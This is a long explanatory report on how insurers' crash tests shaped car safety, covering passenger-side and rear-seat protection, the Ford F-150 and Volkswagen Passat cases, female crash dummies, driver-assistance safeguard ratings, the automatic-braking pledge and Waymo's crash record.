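The IIHS warned in its 2016 announcement that it might start rating the passenger's side, and it published a protocol for doing so in July 2017. The first official ratings came that October, in IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). All 13 cars had good driver-side ratings, but on the passenger's side the Volkswagen Jetta was rated acceptable and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were rated marginal.

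None of the 13 cars had a marginal or poor structure. The most common problem was inconsistent airbag protection for the passenger's head, which occurred in five cars. Mueller thought that some manufacturers had responded to the 2016 study, because many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the IIHS test and for an angled crash test that the government was considering. The study is less likely to explain the sound structures, because most of the cars were 2017 models and their makers must have settled the basic designs before June 2016. Several companies had therefore probably built both sides properly without a passenger-side test.

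A car could earn the same rating on both sides even if one side allowed more intrusion. The Mazda 6 had nine inches of intrusion at the lower door-hinge pillar on the passenger side, compared with five on the driver's side. It still earned a good rating overall because its belts and airbags worked well and the dummies showed no likely injuries.

The IIHS then added the new test to the criteria for its higher award, Top Safety Pick+. As IIHS's *2018 Top Safety Picks* sets out, a car needed a good or acceptable rating on the passenger's side and still needed a good rating on the driver's side. Consumer Reports listed 15 cars that met the new criteria. Another 47 won the lower award, according to *IIHS Toughens Up Crash-Test Standards for 2018*. That award did not require the passenger-side test.

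Results still improved quickly. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned good passenger-side ratings in April 2018, compared with one of seven in that class two years earlier. Midsize SUVs did less well that June, when the Ford Explorer and the Jeep Grand Cherokee both received poor ratings. By 2023, nearly all ratings were good on the passenger's side too, according to IIHS. The early ratings may have made the market look slightly better than it was, because carmakers could submit their own test data for models they expected to do well.

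Some cars took much longer. Volkswagen sold the American Passat in one basic design from 2012. For 2016, the company strengthened the door pillars and sills and lengthened the side curtain airbags, and the driver's side earned a good rating. According to IIHS, Volkswagen didn't make changes aimed at passenger-side crashes until the 2020 models, after the marginal rating of 2017.

### Gaming or a sensible order of work

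From the 2016 results, carmakers appear to have gamed the test by designing for the score rather than the safety it was meant to measure. Toyota, however, said it had acted immediately on the driver's side rather than wait until it could re-engineer both sides, and that cars on its new platforms, beginning with the 2016 Prius, had improvements on both.

Some manufacturers told Mueller that they could improve more models in the short term if they changed only the driver's side. The IIHS largely supported this. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term".

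The arithmetic behind the advice is reasonable. Suppose a company's engineers have time to strengthen ten corners, its ten models sell equally well, and one car in four carries a front passenger. For every ten cars on the road, strengthening the driver's side of all ten models protects ten drivers, while strengthening both sides of five models protects five drivers and, on average, 1.25 passengers. The advantage shrinks if the second side takes less time to design than the first, as it probably does once engineers know what works.

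If carmakers were only doing the driver's side first and the passenger side later, cars designed after 2012 should protect both sides about equally, and several did. The Tucson, the only one of the seven SUVs with a good passenger-side rating, was also the newest design, and the previous Tucson had earned a poor rating on the driver's side. The two worst midsize SUVs in 2018 were the oldest in their group, both dating from the 2011 model year (The Truth About Cars, *Two Aging Midsize SUVs Fail Latest Round of Crash Tests*, 2018). The Explorer was only marginal on the driver's side too (Fortune, 2018), so it looks more like a car Ford had neglected than one it had strengthened on one side.

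Other cars fit the theory badly. In *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, the software engineer Dan Luu goes through the IIHS's ratings make by make. He describes a Hyundai that went on sale in 2017, five years after the small overlap test began. It was rated good on the driver's side from the start but needed two rounds of changes to earn the same rating on the passenger's side. Two Volkswagens introduced in 2015 were rated good on the driver's side and only acceptable on the passenger's side, though their designers may have finished much of the work before 2012.

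The IIHS lost some patience too. Mueller told The New York Times in 2016 that "the short term doesn't last forever", and a year later the institute wrote that some manufacturers had given "short shrift" to the right side of the car.

On balance, sequencing explains well why the driver's side came first, but less well why the passenger's side took so long to follow. Some companies strengthened both sides without a passenger-side test. Others, such as Volkswagen with the American Passat, acted only after a bad rating, and nobody knows when they would have acted without one.

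Whatever the carmakers intended, buyers were misinformed. Mueller said that people expect a good rating to apply to both sides of a vehicle. The IIHS knew that manufacturers were concentrating on the driver's side and had encouraged them to do so, yet the RAV4, the Rogue and the Forester each won one of its two awards for 2015. The carmakers did not exactly deceive the IIHS, but buyers and their front-seat passengers lacked the information it had. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, though nobody knows how many of those crashes resembled the test.

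### Why the first results matter most

The first results of a new test are easier to interpret than later ones, because they come mostly from cars designed without the test in mind. Luu calls this out-of-sample testing, a statistics term for checking a model against data not used to build it. He counted only car models released before a test began or at about the same time.

His detailed results cover 14 makes, although his conclusion refers to 12. Every Volvo he examined earned a good rating in the roof test and both small overlap tests when the IIHS introduced them, although one model had a small change to its airbag timing. His driver-side counts for the other makes add up to 41 ratings of unmodified models, of which two were good, eight acceptable, 18 marginal and 13 poor.

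The passenger-side results then helped distinguish the companies that had learned a general lesson from those that had fixed only the tested corner. Both BMWs with relevant driver-side ratings were rated marginal at first, but all five with passenger-side ratings were rated good. Mercedes showed a similar pattern. Toyota's passenger-side ratings generally matched its driver-side ratings from before it made changes.

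Volvo did well on the small overlap test because it had been running a similar crash test in its own laboratory since the late 1980s and designing cars around the results. Other carmakers could have done the same, because researchers had been linking these crashes to many deaths since at least the 1990s, and the IIHS published its own study of them in 2009.

Luu slightly overstates the case in concluding that only Volvo took such crashes seriously before the IIHS embarrassed the other carmakers. Both of the good ratings among the 41 went to Hondas, and the Acura TL, from Honda's luxury brand, matched the Volvo S60's overall rating in 2012. Volvo also didn't lead in every new test. When the IIHS published the first results of a tougher side test in 2021, for small SUVs, Volvo's entry was rated acceptable. The only good rating went to the Mazda CX-5, one of the cars found in 2016 to have a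 hidden gap in protection between the driver and passenger sides.

The data are also limited, as Luu admits. Tesla had only one model with a relevant driver-side rating, and Chevrolet and Subaru each had only one on the passenger side. When a company changed a car to improve its score, the IIHS often published only the later rating, so readers can't tell whether the original design was much worse or nearly as good.

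Most ratings depend on a single crash, and a repeat test can have a different result. The IIHS crashed the Dodge Dart twice only because the cameras inside lost power the first time. The driver's door stayed shut in the first crash and opened in the second.

Death rates are little help in checking Luu's ranking. In three successive IIHS reports on driver deaths by model, Volvos appeared among the best in their class, then around the middle, then among the worst. With so few models and so few deaths, much of that movement is probably chance. Driver deaths also can't show whether a carmaker neglected the passenger's side. The crash test results are good evidence that most carmakers had not prepared for small overlap crashes, but much weaker evidence about which make is safest.

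### The Passat in China

In China, a new test by an insurance industry body had a similar effect on the driver's side. Many insurers there thought C-NCAP, the established crash programme run by a government-backed agency, did not distinguish well enough between cars. An industry institute developed its own ratings, the China Insurance Automotive Safety Index (C-IASI), and began publishing results in 2018. Its front test uses a 25% overlap, while C-NCAP's uses 40%.

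The Volkswagen Passat had passed the C-NCAP test. In the insurers' test in late 2019, the pillar beside the windscreen fractured and the dummy's face hit the dashboard after barely touching the airbag, Motor1 reported. Video of the crash drew millions of views. According to Reuters' *Wolfsburg, we have a problem* (2021), Volkswagen assembled dozens of engineers and managers within days, and early in 2020 they decided to add metal parts to the front of the Passat and several other models. Two people with direct knowledge put the cost at about 400 yuan, or $62, per car.

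Volkswagen argued that the test simulated head-on collisions between cars, which it said were less likely in China because highways there have central barriers. This is only a partial defence, since the test also simulates a car hitting a tree or a pole. The company already knew how to pass such a test, because the American Passat had a good driver-side rating from the 2016 model year. But Volkswagen may not have been able to copy the parts to the Chinese car, since Passats sold in different markets are often fundamentally different vehicles, according to Reuters.

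Passat sales in China fell by 32% in 2020, against 6.8% for all passenger cars. Volkswagen attributed the slump at the joint venture that makes the car mainly to the backlash over the crash test, and also to its model range and a chip shortage. The pandemic makes the size of the backlash's effect uncertain. Other cars that did badly in the same test caused no comparable outcry, so the damage to sales seems to have depended on publicity as much as on the rating. The strengthened Passat went on sale in mid-2020, about six months after the failed test, and passed. In the American Passat, Volkswagen had not fixed the passenger side until four model years after the driver's side.

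## Untested cabs, markets and back seats

When a model comes in several body styles, the IIHS normally crashes only the best-selling one. This saves money but lets a carmaker predict which version the institute will buy. In 2015 a trade newspaper noticed that Ford had added crash protection to only one version of its F-150 pickup, the best-selling vehicle in the United States.

### The F-150's steel bars

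Ford sold the truck with three cabs. The SuperCrew, a crew cab, had four full doors and a full back seat. The SuperCab, an extended cab, had small rear doors and a compact back seat, and the regular cab was smaller still. Ford welded steel tubes about a foot long to the frame in front of and behind each front wheel, but only on the SuperCrew. In a small overlap crash these tubes, which engineers call wheel blockers, push the wheel outwards and help keep it out of the cabin. They cost about $50 to $58 each, according to Automotive News (2015).

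The IIHS had crashed a SuperCrew that April and planned no other F-150 tests. When Automotive News told it about the missing bars, it delayed its report and crashed a SuperCab on 11 June. The SuperCrew's cabin had stayed intact, and that truck earned a good rating. According to IIHS (2015), the crash pushed the SuperCab's brake pedal and the panel behind it 10 to 13 inches towards the driver, and the steering column nearly eight inches. The dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the instrument panel. The SuperCab earned a poor rating for structure and a marginal one overall.

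NHTSA had tested all three cabs that spring and given each its top rating for frontal and side crashes, and Ford advertised those ratings. NHTSA's tests did not include the kind of crash that exposed the weakness, and the IIHS, which did test for it, had tested only one of the cabs.

In May, a Ford spokeswoman told Automotive News with unusual frankness that the company designs each cab to "meet regulatory requirements and achieve public domain ratings", and said the ratings she meant were from crash testing. By July, Ford had a different explanation, which Ausick (2015) reports in *Ford Responds To F-150 Safety Test Concerns*: the F-150 programme was "well under way" when the IIHS introduced the small overlap test. Ford said it had therefore dealt first with the SuperCrew, which made up 83% of retail sales, and would add protection to the other cabs for 2016.

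Both parts of this defence are weaker than they look. Joe Nolan of the IIHS said the institute had told carmakers about the test roughly two years before it began in 2012, and the new SuperCrew did not enter production until 2014. The 83% also covers only retail buyers. Ford told Automotive News that the SuperCrew made up 70% of all F-150 sales, which would mean that three trucks in ten lacked the bars. The overall share is probably lower because fleet buyers choose the cheaper cabs more often.

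Nolan also gave Ford credit for fitting the bars on both sides of the truck. The IIHS did not yet test the passenger's side, so a company that only wanted the rating could have left them off there. Ford seems to have taken the crash seriously in the truck it expected the IIHS to test, but to have postponed the same work on trucks it thought would go untested.

For 2016 Ford gave the SuperCab wheel blockers and reinforced its door-hinge pillars and sills, according to Consumer Reports. In the new test the brake pedal moved 12 centimetres and the steering column only three, according to the IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150*, and the truck earned a good rating. The blockers added about 30 pounds (Gritzinger, 2016, *Aluminum F-150 Garners More Safety Kudos*). Since the SuperCab also needed other new parts, Ford's claim that each cab required its own engineering has some merit. The regular cab got blockers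 too, but the IIHS did not test it. Ford did not plan to recall the 2015 trucks it had already sold without blockers.

### How many versions to test

The IIHS decided to test the two most popular body styles of every large pickup. It published the first results in April 2016, in a release that The Auto Channel's *Complete IIHS 2016 Pick-up Crash Tests* (2016) reprints. The small overlap ratings were as follows:

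| Pickup | Extended cab | Crew cab |
|---|---|---|
| Ford F-150, 2015 | Marginal | Good |
| Ford F-150, 2016 | Good | Good |
| Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra, 2016 | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Toyota Tundra, 2016 | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Ram 1500, 2016 | Marginal | Marginal |

The General Motors and Toyota crew cabs did worse, although the crew cab is generally the more popular style and so the one the IIHS would normally have tested. These companies had evidently not strengthened one version to do well in the test. The gap may exist because a crew cab is bigger and heavier, so it carries more energy into the barrier. Body styles can therefore differ a good deal even when nobody is designing for the test, and a rating for one may overstate or understate the safety of the others.

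Crash-testing every version of a vehicle is impractical. Nolan said it would be a "Pandora's box" if the IIHS had to test every combination of cab, cargo bed and engine. A truck with three cabs, two beds and four engines would need 24 crashes, each destroying a new truck. Still, some vehicles share a rating despite noticeable differences. Luu cites the Kia Stinger, which shares the Genesis G70's rating even though it is six inches longer and its heaviest version weighs about 500 pounds more than the G70 that the IIHS crashed.

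The IIHS can be stricter when a test doesn't destroy the car. According to the IIHS, carmakers often sold their best headlights only as expensive options, so a model could be available with excellent headlights while most of the cars sold had poor ones. To win an award, a model now needs acceptable or good headlights on every trim level. Since 2026, its automatic braking system must also earn the required ratings as standard equipment. These rules remove the advantage of preparing one version for the test, because the worst version decides whether the model qualifies.

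### A second Dart and a second NP300

Two copies of the same version can also perform differently. The Dodge Dart's door opened only in the accidental second test. The car's lower door-hinge pillar moved 21 centimetres in the first crash and 35 in the second, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front*. The institute averaged the results and lowered the car's score for belts, airbags and dummy movement to marginal. There had been some warning in the first crash, when one of the door's hinges tore away.

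The 14-centimetre difference, about five and a half inches, is larger than the four-inch gap between the driver's and passenger's sides of the Mazda 6 at the same pillar. A gap of that size, from one crash on each side, is weak evidence that the maker favoured the driver. The Toyota RAV4's 13-inch gap is much harder to put down to chance.

Cars sold under similar names in different countries can differ far more. In 2020 Global NCAP, a charity programme that supports crash testing around the world, crashed a new Nissan NP300 pickup made for Africa into a used 2015 Navara NP300 made for Europe. Global NCAP concluded that the driver of the new truck would probably have died and the driver of the used one would probably have walked away. The African truck also lacked electronic stability control. Luu cites the crash as evidence that carmakers save money on safety where no published ratings put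 pressure on them.

The comparison is less direct than the names suggest. The African truck was a 1997 design that Nissan had stopped selling in Europe more than ten years earlier, according to Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard’*. Nissan had kept selling an old truck rather than removing safety parts from a new one. Europe had both stricter laws and longer-established crash ratings, so the crash can't show how much of the difference was due to either. One market's models also aren't always safer in every type of crash. Luu mentions a report that found European models safer in frontal and side crashes and American models safer in rollovers, and attributed the differences to regulation.

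### Why the back seat fell behind

Even Ford's SuperCrew had a weakness that the older tests did not measure. IIHS's *2023 Ford F-150* lists good ratings for it in the original moderate overlap test and on both sides in the small overlap test, but a poor rating in the updated moderate overlap test, which adds a passenger in the back seat.

People in the back used to be much less likely than those in front to die in this kind of crash, because the main danger was the front of the cabin collapsing. Carmakers then built cabins that hardly deform and gave the front seats airbags and better belts. In a crash, a tensioner pulls the belt tight at once, so that the body starts to slow down with the car. A force limiter then lets out some of the belt to reduce the load on the chest. When the IIHS updated its test in 2022, fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back.

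Belted people in the back of vehicles from the 2007 model year onwards face a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). This is because protection in the front improved and the back didn't keep up, not because the back became more dangerous. The back is still the safest place for children under 13.

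The IIHS tests probably contributed to this gap. Until 2022 no US frontal crash test had a dummy in the back seat, so carmakers gained nothing in the ratings by improving protection there. But back seats are often empty, so a company that cared only about saving lives would also have started with the front. It is harder to defend how long carmakers left proven belt technology out of the back once they were fitting it in the front.

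The updated test keeps the original speed, barrier and 40% overlap, and the car must still protect the driver. A second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, sits behind the driver. For a good rating, measurements from this dummy must not show an excessive risk of injury to the head, neck, chest, abdomen or thigh. Engineers also check that the dummy's head stays clear of the front seat and that its body does not slide under the lap belt, which can cause internal injuries. A pressure sensor on the dummy's chest tracks the position of the shoulder belt.

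All of the first 15 small SUVs had earned good ratings in the original test. In the new one, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. The Hyundai Tucson, the best performer in the passenger-side study, was rated poor. Volvo again did well in a new test, earning one of the two good ratings. The other went to the Ford Escape, but only those built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear belts. That was seven months before the IIHS published the results, so at least one of the 15 may not have been a true out-of-sample case.

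The IIHS had to correct its scoring a year later. It had not finished checking a better measure, so it had begun with a simple rule that capped a car's chest score if the shoulder belt sat too high. IIHS (2024) explains that this rule gave an artificial advantage to cars with high belts. Under the new formula, which combines belt position with chest compression, five vehicles moved up and eight moved down. The institute had warned carmakers about most of the change. It accepted some inaccurate ratings to start pressing for better back seats a year sooner.

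The Nissan Kicks, a small SUV, shows how little a carmaker may need to change to improve a rating. Nissan redesigned it for the 2025 model year, when the updated test was already in use, but it still earned a poor rating. Nissan then changed the rear seat belts, and vehicles built after June 2026 are rated good, according to IIHS (2026). The change also earned the Kicks a Top Safety Pick award that October. If the belts alone made the difference, the car's basic structure was probably not the problem.

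The award covers only the later vehicles, so two people who bought a 2026 Kicks a few months apart may have very different protection in the back seat. Build-date cutoffs are now common in the IIHS's lists because several companies have improved their cars partway through a model year to qualify. Buyers have to check the build date as well as the model, much as F-150 buyers in 2015 had to check the cab type.

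### Testing with an average man

The driver in every IIHS frontal rating test is a dummy modelled on an average American man of the 1970s, 5 feet 9 inches tall and 171 pounds. The small female dummy, 4 feet 11 inches tall and 108 pounds, is largely a scaled-down version of the male one. Critics argue that carmakers have designed their belts and airbags to suit the male dummy and that women are injured more often as a result.

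Women are more likely than men to be injured in a crash. NHTSA reported in January 2026 that women were 46% more likely than men to have a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash, and 128% more likely to have one to the foot or ankle. According to Carscoops, researchers at Graz University of Technology found a 60% greater risk of injury for women in Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024. The gap in deaths has nearly closed. Women were 18% more likely than men to die in comparable crashes in NHTSA's full sample, but only 2.9% more likely in vehicles from 2015 to 2020.

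The US government announced a more lifelike female dummy in November 2025 and will consider it for its own crash tests, according to McMurray and McAvoy (2025). Humanetics, which makes the dummy and has a commercial interest in its adoption, argues that it represents the female neck, collarbone, pelvis and legs much more accurately. The dummy costs around $1 million with all its sensors, about twice as much as the current one, according to Fortune (2025).

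The IIHS has used a small female dummy in its side tests since 2003, including in the driver's seat, but it has resisted putting one in the driver's seat in its frontal tests. Its case depends on a study of crashes from 1998 to 2015, described in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021). In frontal crashes, women were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury and twice as likely to have a serious one. But women more often drove small cars, while men more often drove pickups and more often drove the striking vehicle. When the researchers looked only at similar crashes, most of the difference in serious injuries disappeared, but women were still twice as likely to have a moderate injury and more than two and a half times as likely to have a moderate leg injury.

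Jermakian (2022), a vice president of the IIHS, presents the institute's argument in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*. The male dummy weighs about as much as today's average woman, and no dummy represented a woman of average size. She doubts that a smaller female version would reveal anything new about leg injuries. She would rather expand the use of automatic braking, which makes heavy vehicles less dangerous to others, and use computer models that can represent people of any size.

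Jermakian's argument is strong for fatal injuries but weak for leg and foot injuries, where women's extra risk remains after the IIHS's own adjustments. NHTSA's study gives her some support, because a person's height made no significant difference to 86% of the injuries it examined. That counts against simply shrinking the male dummy, but not against using one with a different anatomy. She also objects that researchers don't yet know how to interpret the newer dummies' readings, but testers can learn this partly by using them. The IIHS was about to launch its back-seat test with a chest measure that it had not finished validating.

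### Adding, tightening and retiring tests

The IIHS gets the ideas for most of its new tests by studying deaths and injuries in cars that already have good ratings. The small overlap test began this way, as did the tougher side test of 2021. People were still dying in severe side crashes, so the newer side test uses a heavier barrier at a higher speed and delivers 82% more energy.

The institute dropped its original whiplash test of seats and head restraints in 2022, when virtually every vehicle earned a good rating. But insurers' data showed that some of those vehicles still led to more injury claims than others. Researchers tested the seats of 36 recent models at three impact speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with higher claim rates in HLDI's data. IIHS (2026) describes the resulting test, which simulates being hit from behind at 20 and 30 miles per hour. It measures, among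 other things, how soon the head restraint meets the head and how far the pelvis moves.

Few other testers could have designed a test this way, because few have claims records from most of an industry. But searching through many measurements on only 36 seats can turn up links by chance, although the IIHS ran further tests to narrow them down. Its researchers also admit they don't fully understand what causes whiplash.

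Another weakness is that the new test uses a male dummy. Luu writes that most carmakers' anti-whiplash systems help men but on average do little for women, while the type that Volvo and Toyota use helps both. Since the IIHS chose its measurements to match real claims, which presumably include women's, the ratings may still reflect some of that difference.

In the first whiplash results, published in January 2026, four of 18 small SUVs were rated good, nine acceptable, two marginal and three poor. Two of the three rated poor, the Hyundai Tucson and the Mazda CX-50, won the institute's higher award, Top Safety Pick+, two months later. The award's criteria did not yet include the new test.

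The IIHS usually publishes a test's results for a while before tying the test to an award, then raises the requirement in steps. In 2024, a model needed at least an acceptable rating in the updated moderate overlap test to win Top Safety Pick+, but could still qualify for the lower award, Top Safety Pick, with a good rating in the original test. In 2025, Top Safety Pick required an acceptable rating in the updated test, and Top Safety Pick+ required a good rating. In 2026, both awards require a good rating.

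Each time the rules tightened, some carmakers lost their awards, at least for a time. Only 48 models qualified in March 2025, compared with 71 a year earlier (IIHS, 2025). By December, after several companies had improved their cars, the total for the year had reached 84 (IIHS, 2025). The rules tightened again in 2026, and 63 models still qualified by March.

The pressure has worked unevenly. About 60% of the 2025 models that the IIHS had tested by March 2025 earned good or acceptable ratings in the updated moderate overlap test, but no minivan from 2023 onwards had. No minivan won an award in March 2026, although families buy them mainly to carry people in the back. Buyers who want a minivan can't choose a better-rated one, so each maker may lose few sales by delaying improvements.

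Carmakers responded faster to the test of automatic emergency braking. The original version ran at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and by the end of 2022 every vehicle tested earned the top score. The new version runs at 31, 37 and 43 miles per hour and adds a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as obstacles. In April 2024, only three of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good or acceptable rating (IIHS, 2024). Ten months later, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles tested did (IIHS, *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, 2025).

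Some of that improvement may come from the choice of vehicles, because the second group included many larger and luxury models. But IIHS (2026) reports a similar share, more than 70%, among 85 models from 2025, and more than 77% among the 2026 models tested by March. The test did not count towards any award until 2026, so carmakers had made most of this progress before a poor result could deny them an award, though they may have expected the change. They can probably also improve sensors and software faster than a car's frame.

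Retiring a test frees money for new ones but removes carmakers' reward for doing well in the old one. This matters little for the moderate overlap and side tests, because the newer versions are at least as demanding. But head restraints had no IIHS rating between 2022 and 2026. The IIHS also ended its roof strength test in 2022 without replacing it, and the federal standard still allows roofs that the IIHS would have rated marginal. A carmaker could now save weight or money by building a weaker roof than before, without losing a rating or breaking the law.

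## Insurers' tests of driver-assistance and driverless systems

The IIHS now evaluates AI systems as well as crash protection. Many new cars offer partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise. These systems steer and control speed on highways while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain areas and conditions. The IIHS has assessed partial automation with staged tests, much as it assesses crash protection, but it has judged Waymo by its record on the road.

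### Rating the safeguards

In March 2024 the IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems from nine makes, and 11 earned poor ratings. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only the Teammate system on the Lexus LS earned an acceptable rating, and systems on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya earned marginal ones. The LS and the Ariya each offered a second system that was rated poor.

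The IIHS ratings of partial automation cover safeguards against inattention and misuse, not how well the car steers. The IIHS sees little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and its president, David Harkey, warned that these systems can create new risks without such safeguards.

The test protocol, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), has an employee drive the car and misuse the system in prescribed ways. The driver covers the cabin camera with black foil, drapes cheesecloth over a baseball cap to hide the face, looks down at the steering wheel, or holds a foam block the size of a smartphone in both hands. An ankle weight strapped to the steering wheel tests whether the car registers it as a hand. Engineers run nearly every test three times and count the worst result.

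When the driver looks down and holds the block, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it should add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown. The slowdown must start by 35 seconds either way. The car should also call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action.

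The IIHS then adds up demerits in seven categories. A good rating in a category adds none, and lower ratings add the following:

| Category | Demerits if poor | If marginal | If acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt and other safety features stay on | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Driver monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures (each) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Letting the driver steer without switching off | 10 | 6 | 3 |
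| Restarting after a stop in traffic | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lane changes only with the driver's involvement | 5 | – | – |

A total below 10 is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. A system that works with the seat belt unfastened and automatic braking switched off can therefore be rated poor no matter how closely it monitors the driver.

Super Cruise, for example, met every requirement for reminders, emergency procedures and safety features, so it received no demerits in those categories. The three lightest categories can add at most 20 demerits. To be rated marginal, it must have received at least 15 for driver monitoring, the one remaining category.

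The IIHS cannot check everything itself. Under the protocol, the carmaker verifies the results of several tests for systems that work only on certain mapped highways. The IIHS also asks the carmaker whether and how the system calls for help and locks the driver out.

The test conditions are also narrow. Engineers test in daylight and good weather on flat, straight roads, and the driver may not wear sunglasses in tests that track the eyes. A camera that fails to track the driver's eyes at night would not lose points. The published protocol gives the foam block's dimensions, so a carmaker could in principle train its camera to recognise the block without making it much better at detecting real phones.

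These ratings also have less evidence behind them than the crash ratings, which researchers have compared with road deaths. The safeguards protocol cites studies of how drivers behave with partial automation, but no crash records showing that better safeguards prevent crashes.

### When an update changes the product

Harkey saw some reason for optimism because at least one system did well in each category. To him, this meant that the remedies already existed and that some might need only a software update. Such updates can also reach cars that people already own.

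But an update can also make a rating obsolete. The IIHS tests the newest software available and records the version. Even so, the two Tesla systems it rated in March 2024 ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. The IIHS said that manufacturers were already changing their systems and that it might have to adjust the ratings.

The IIHS's usual checks for design changes can catch a new door pillar, which normally arrives with a new model year, but a carmaker can change software at any time, and the change may not be visible from outside. If a company passed the test and then responded to customer complaints by doubling the delay before the first alert, the old rating would stay in place until the company told the IIHS or somebody tested the car again.

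The IIHS expected rapid improvement but has published little since 2024 to show whether it happened. The first ratings were already late. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the institute had planned them for 2022, when a vehicle shortage made testing harder. Between May and October 2026, the institute announced many new crash ratings and awards but no new safeguard ratings (IIHS, 2026).

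Safeguards do not appear to count towards the institute's awards either. The requirements in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) concern crash tests, headlights and crash prevention. Carmakers may still care about the safeguard ratings because Consumer Reports said it would include them in its own scores.

### The automatic-braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking, an older kind of driver assistance, brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. Carmakers adopted it through a voluntary pledge that the IIHS and NHTSA brokered in 2016. Twenty companies promised to fit it to at least 95% of the vehicles they made for the US market. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds, which include large vans and heavy pickups.

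By late 2020 ten companies had met the first target, but five still fitted automatic emergency braking to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis raised its share of vehicles with the system from 43% to more than 95% in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Such a large increase so close to the deadline suggests that the pledge led at least some companies to act sooner.

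All 20 automakers met the first target by the end of 2023. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that Stellantis had become the last of the five companies that sell the heavier vehicles to meet the second target.

However, the pledge required little. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, so a car could pass by slowing from 25 mph to 15 before hitting the obstacle. The heavier vehicles had no separate target, so a company could leave many of them without automatic braking as long as 95% of its whole range had it.

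A 2024 federal rule is much stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Harkey applauded the rule but called the long delay unnecessary.

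The rule may be delayed further. A court challenge to it has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline to 2031. The agency argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", because 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A coalition of safety advocates called the extension an unnecessary delay that endangers road users, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

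The IIHS has praised carmakers for fast progress on the same technology. Both descriptions can be true, because the institute's tougher car-to-car test only goes up to 43 mph, and a car needs about twice the distance to stop from 62 mph as from 43 mph. Carmakers have improved most clearly in the range that the IIHS rates. They may have neglected higher speeds because no rating covered them, or they may have found the problem harder.

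The pledge put basic automatic brakes on nearly every new light vehicle six years before the original federal deadline and eight years before the proposed one, a substantial achievement for a promise with no legal force. But its terms had to suit 20 competing companies, and the pressure for better brakes came from the IIHS's later tests and the federal rule.

### Waymo's crash record

No IIHS rating covers driverless cars, but in July 2026 the institute compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

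Deciding which crashes to count was the hard part. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until 2025 that included even trivial contact. Human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. A direct comparison would therefore have made the driverless cars look far more dangerous than they were.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo and its competitors. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under human control, those that were not really crashes, and two with too little detail, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. If no two of the three researchers agreed,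 all three discussed the case. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

The results by city were as follows:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
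| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | About 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower.

The Austin figure is almost uninformative because it comes from only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been about 55% higher.

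The mix of cities had little effect on Waymo's overall result. It could have made the result look too good, because Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers had the highest crash rate. But at the human rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

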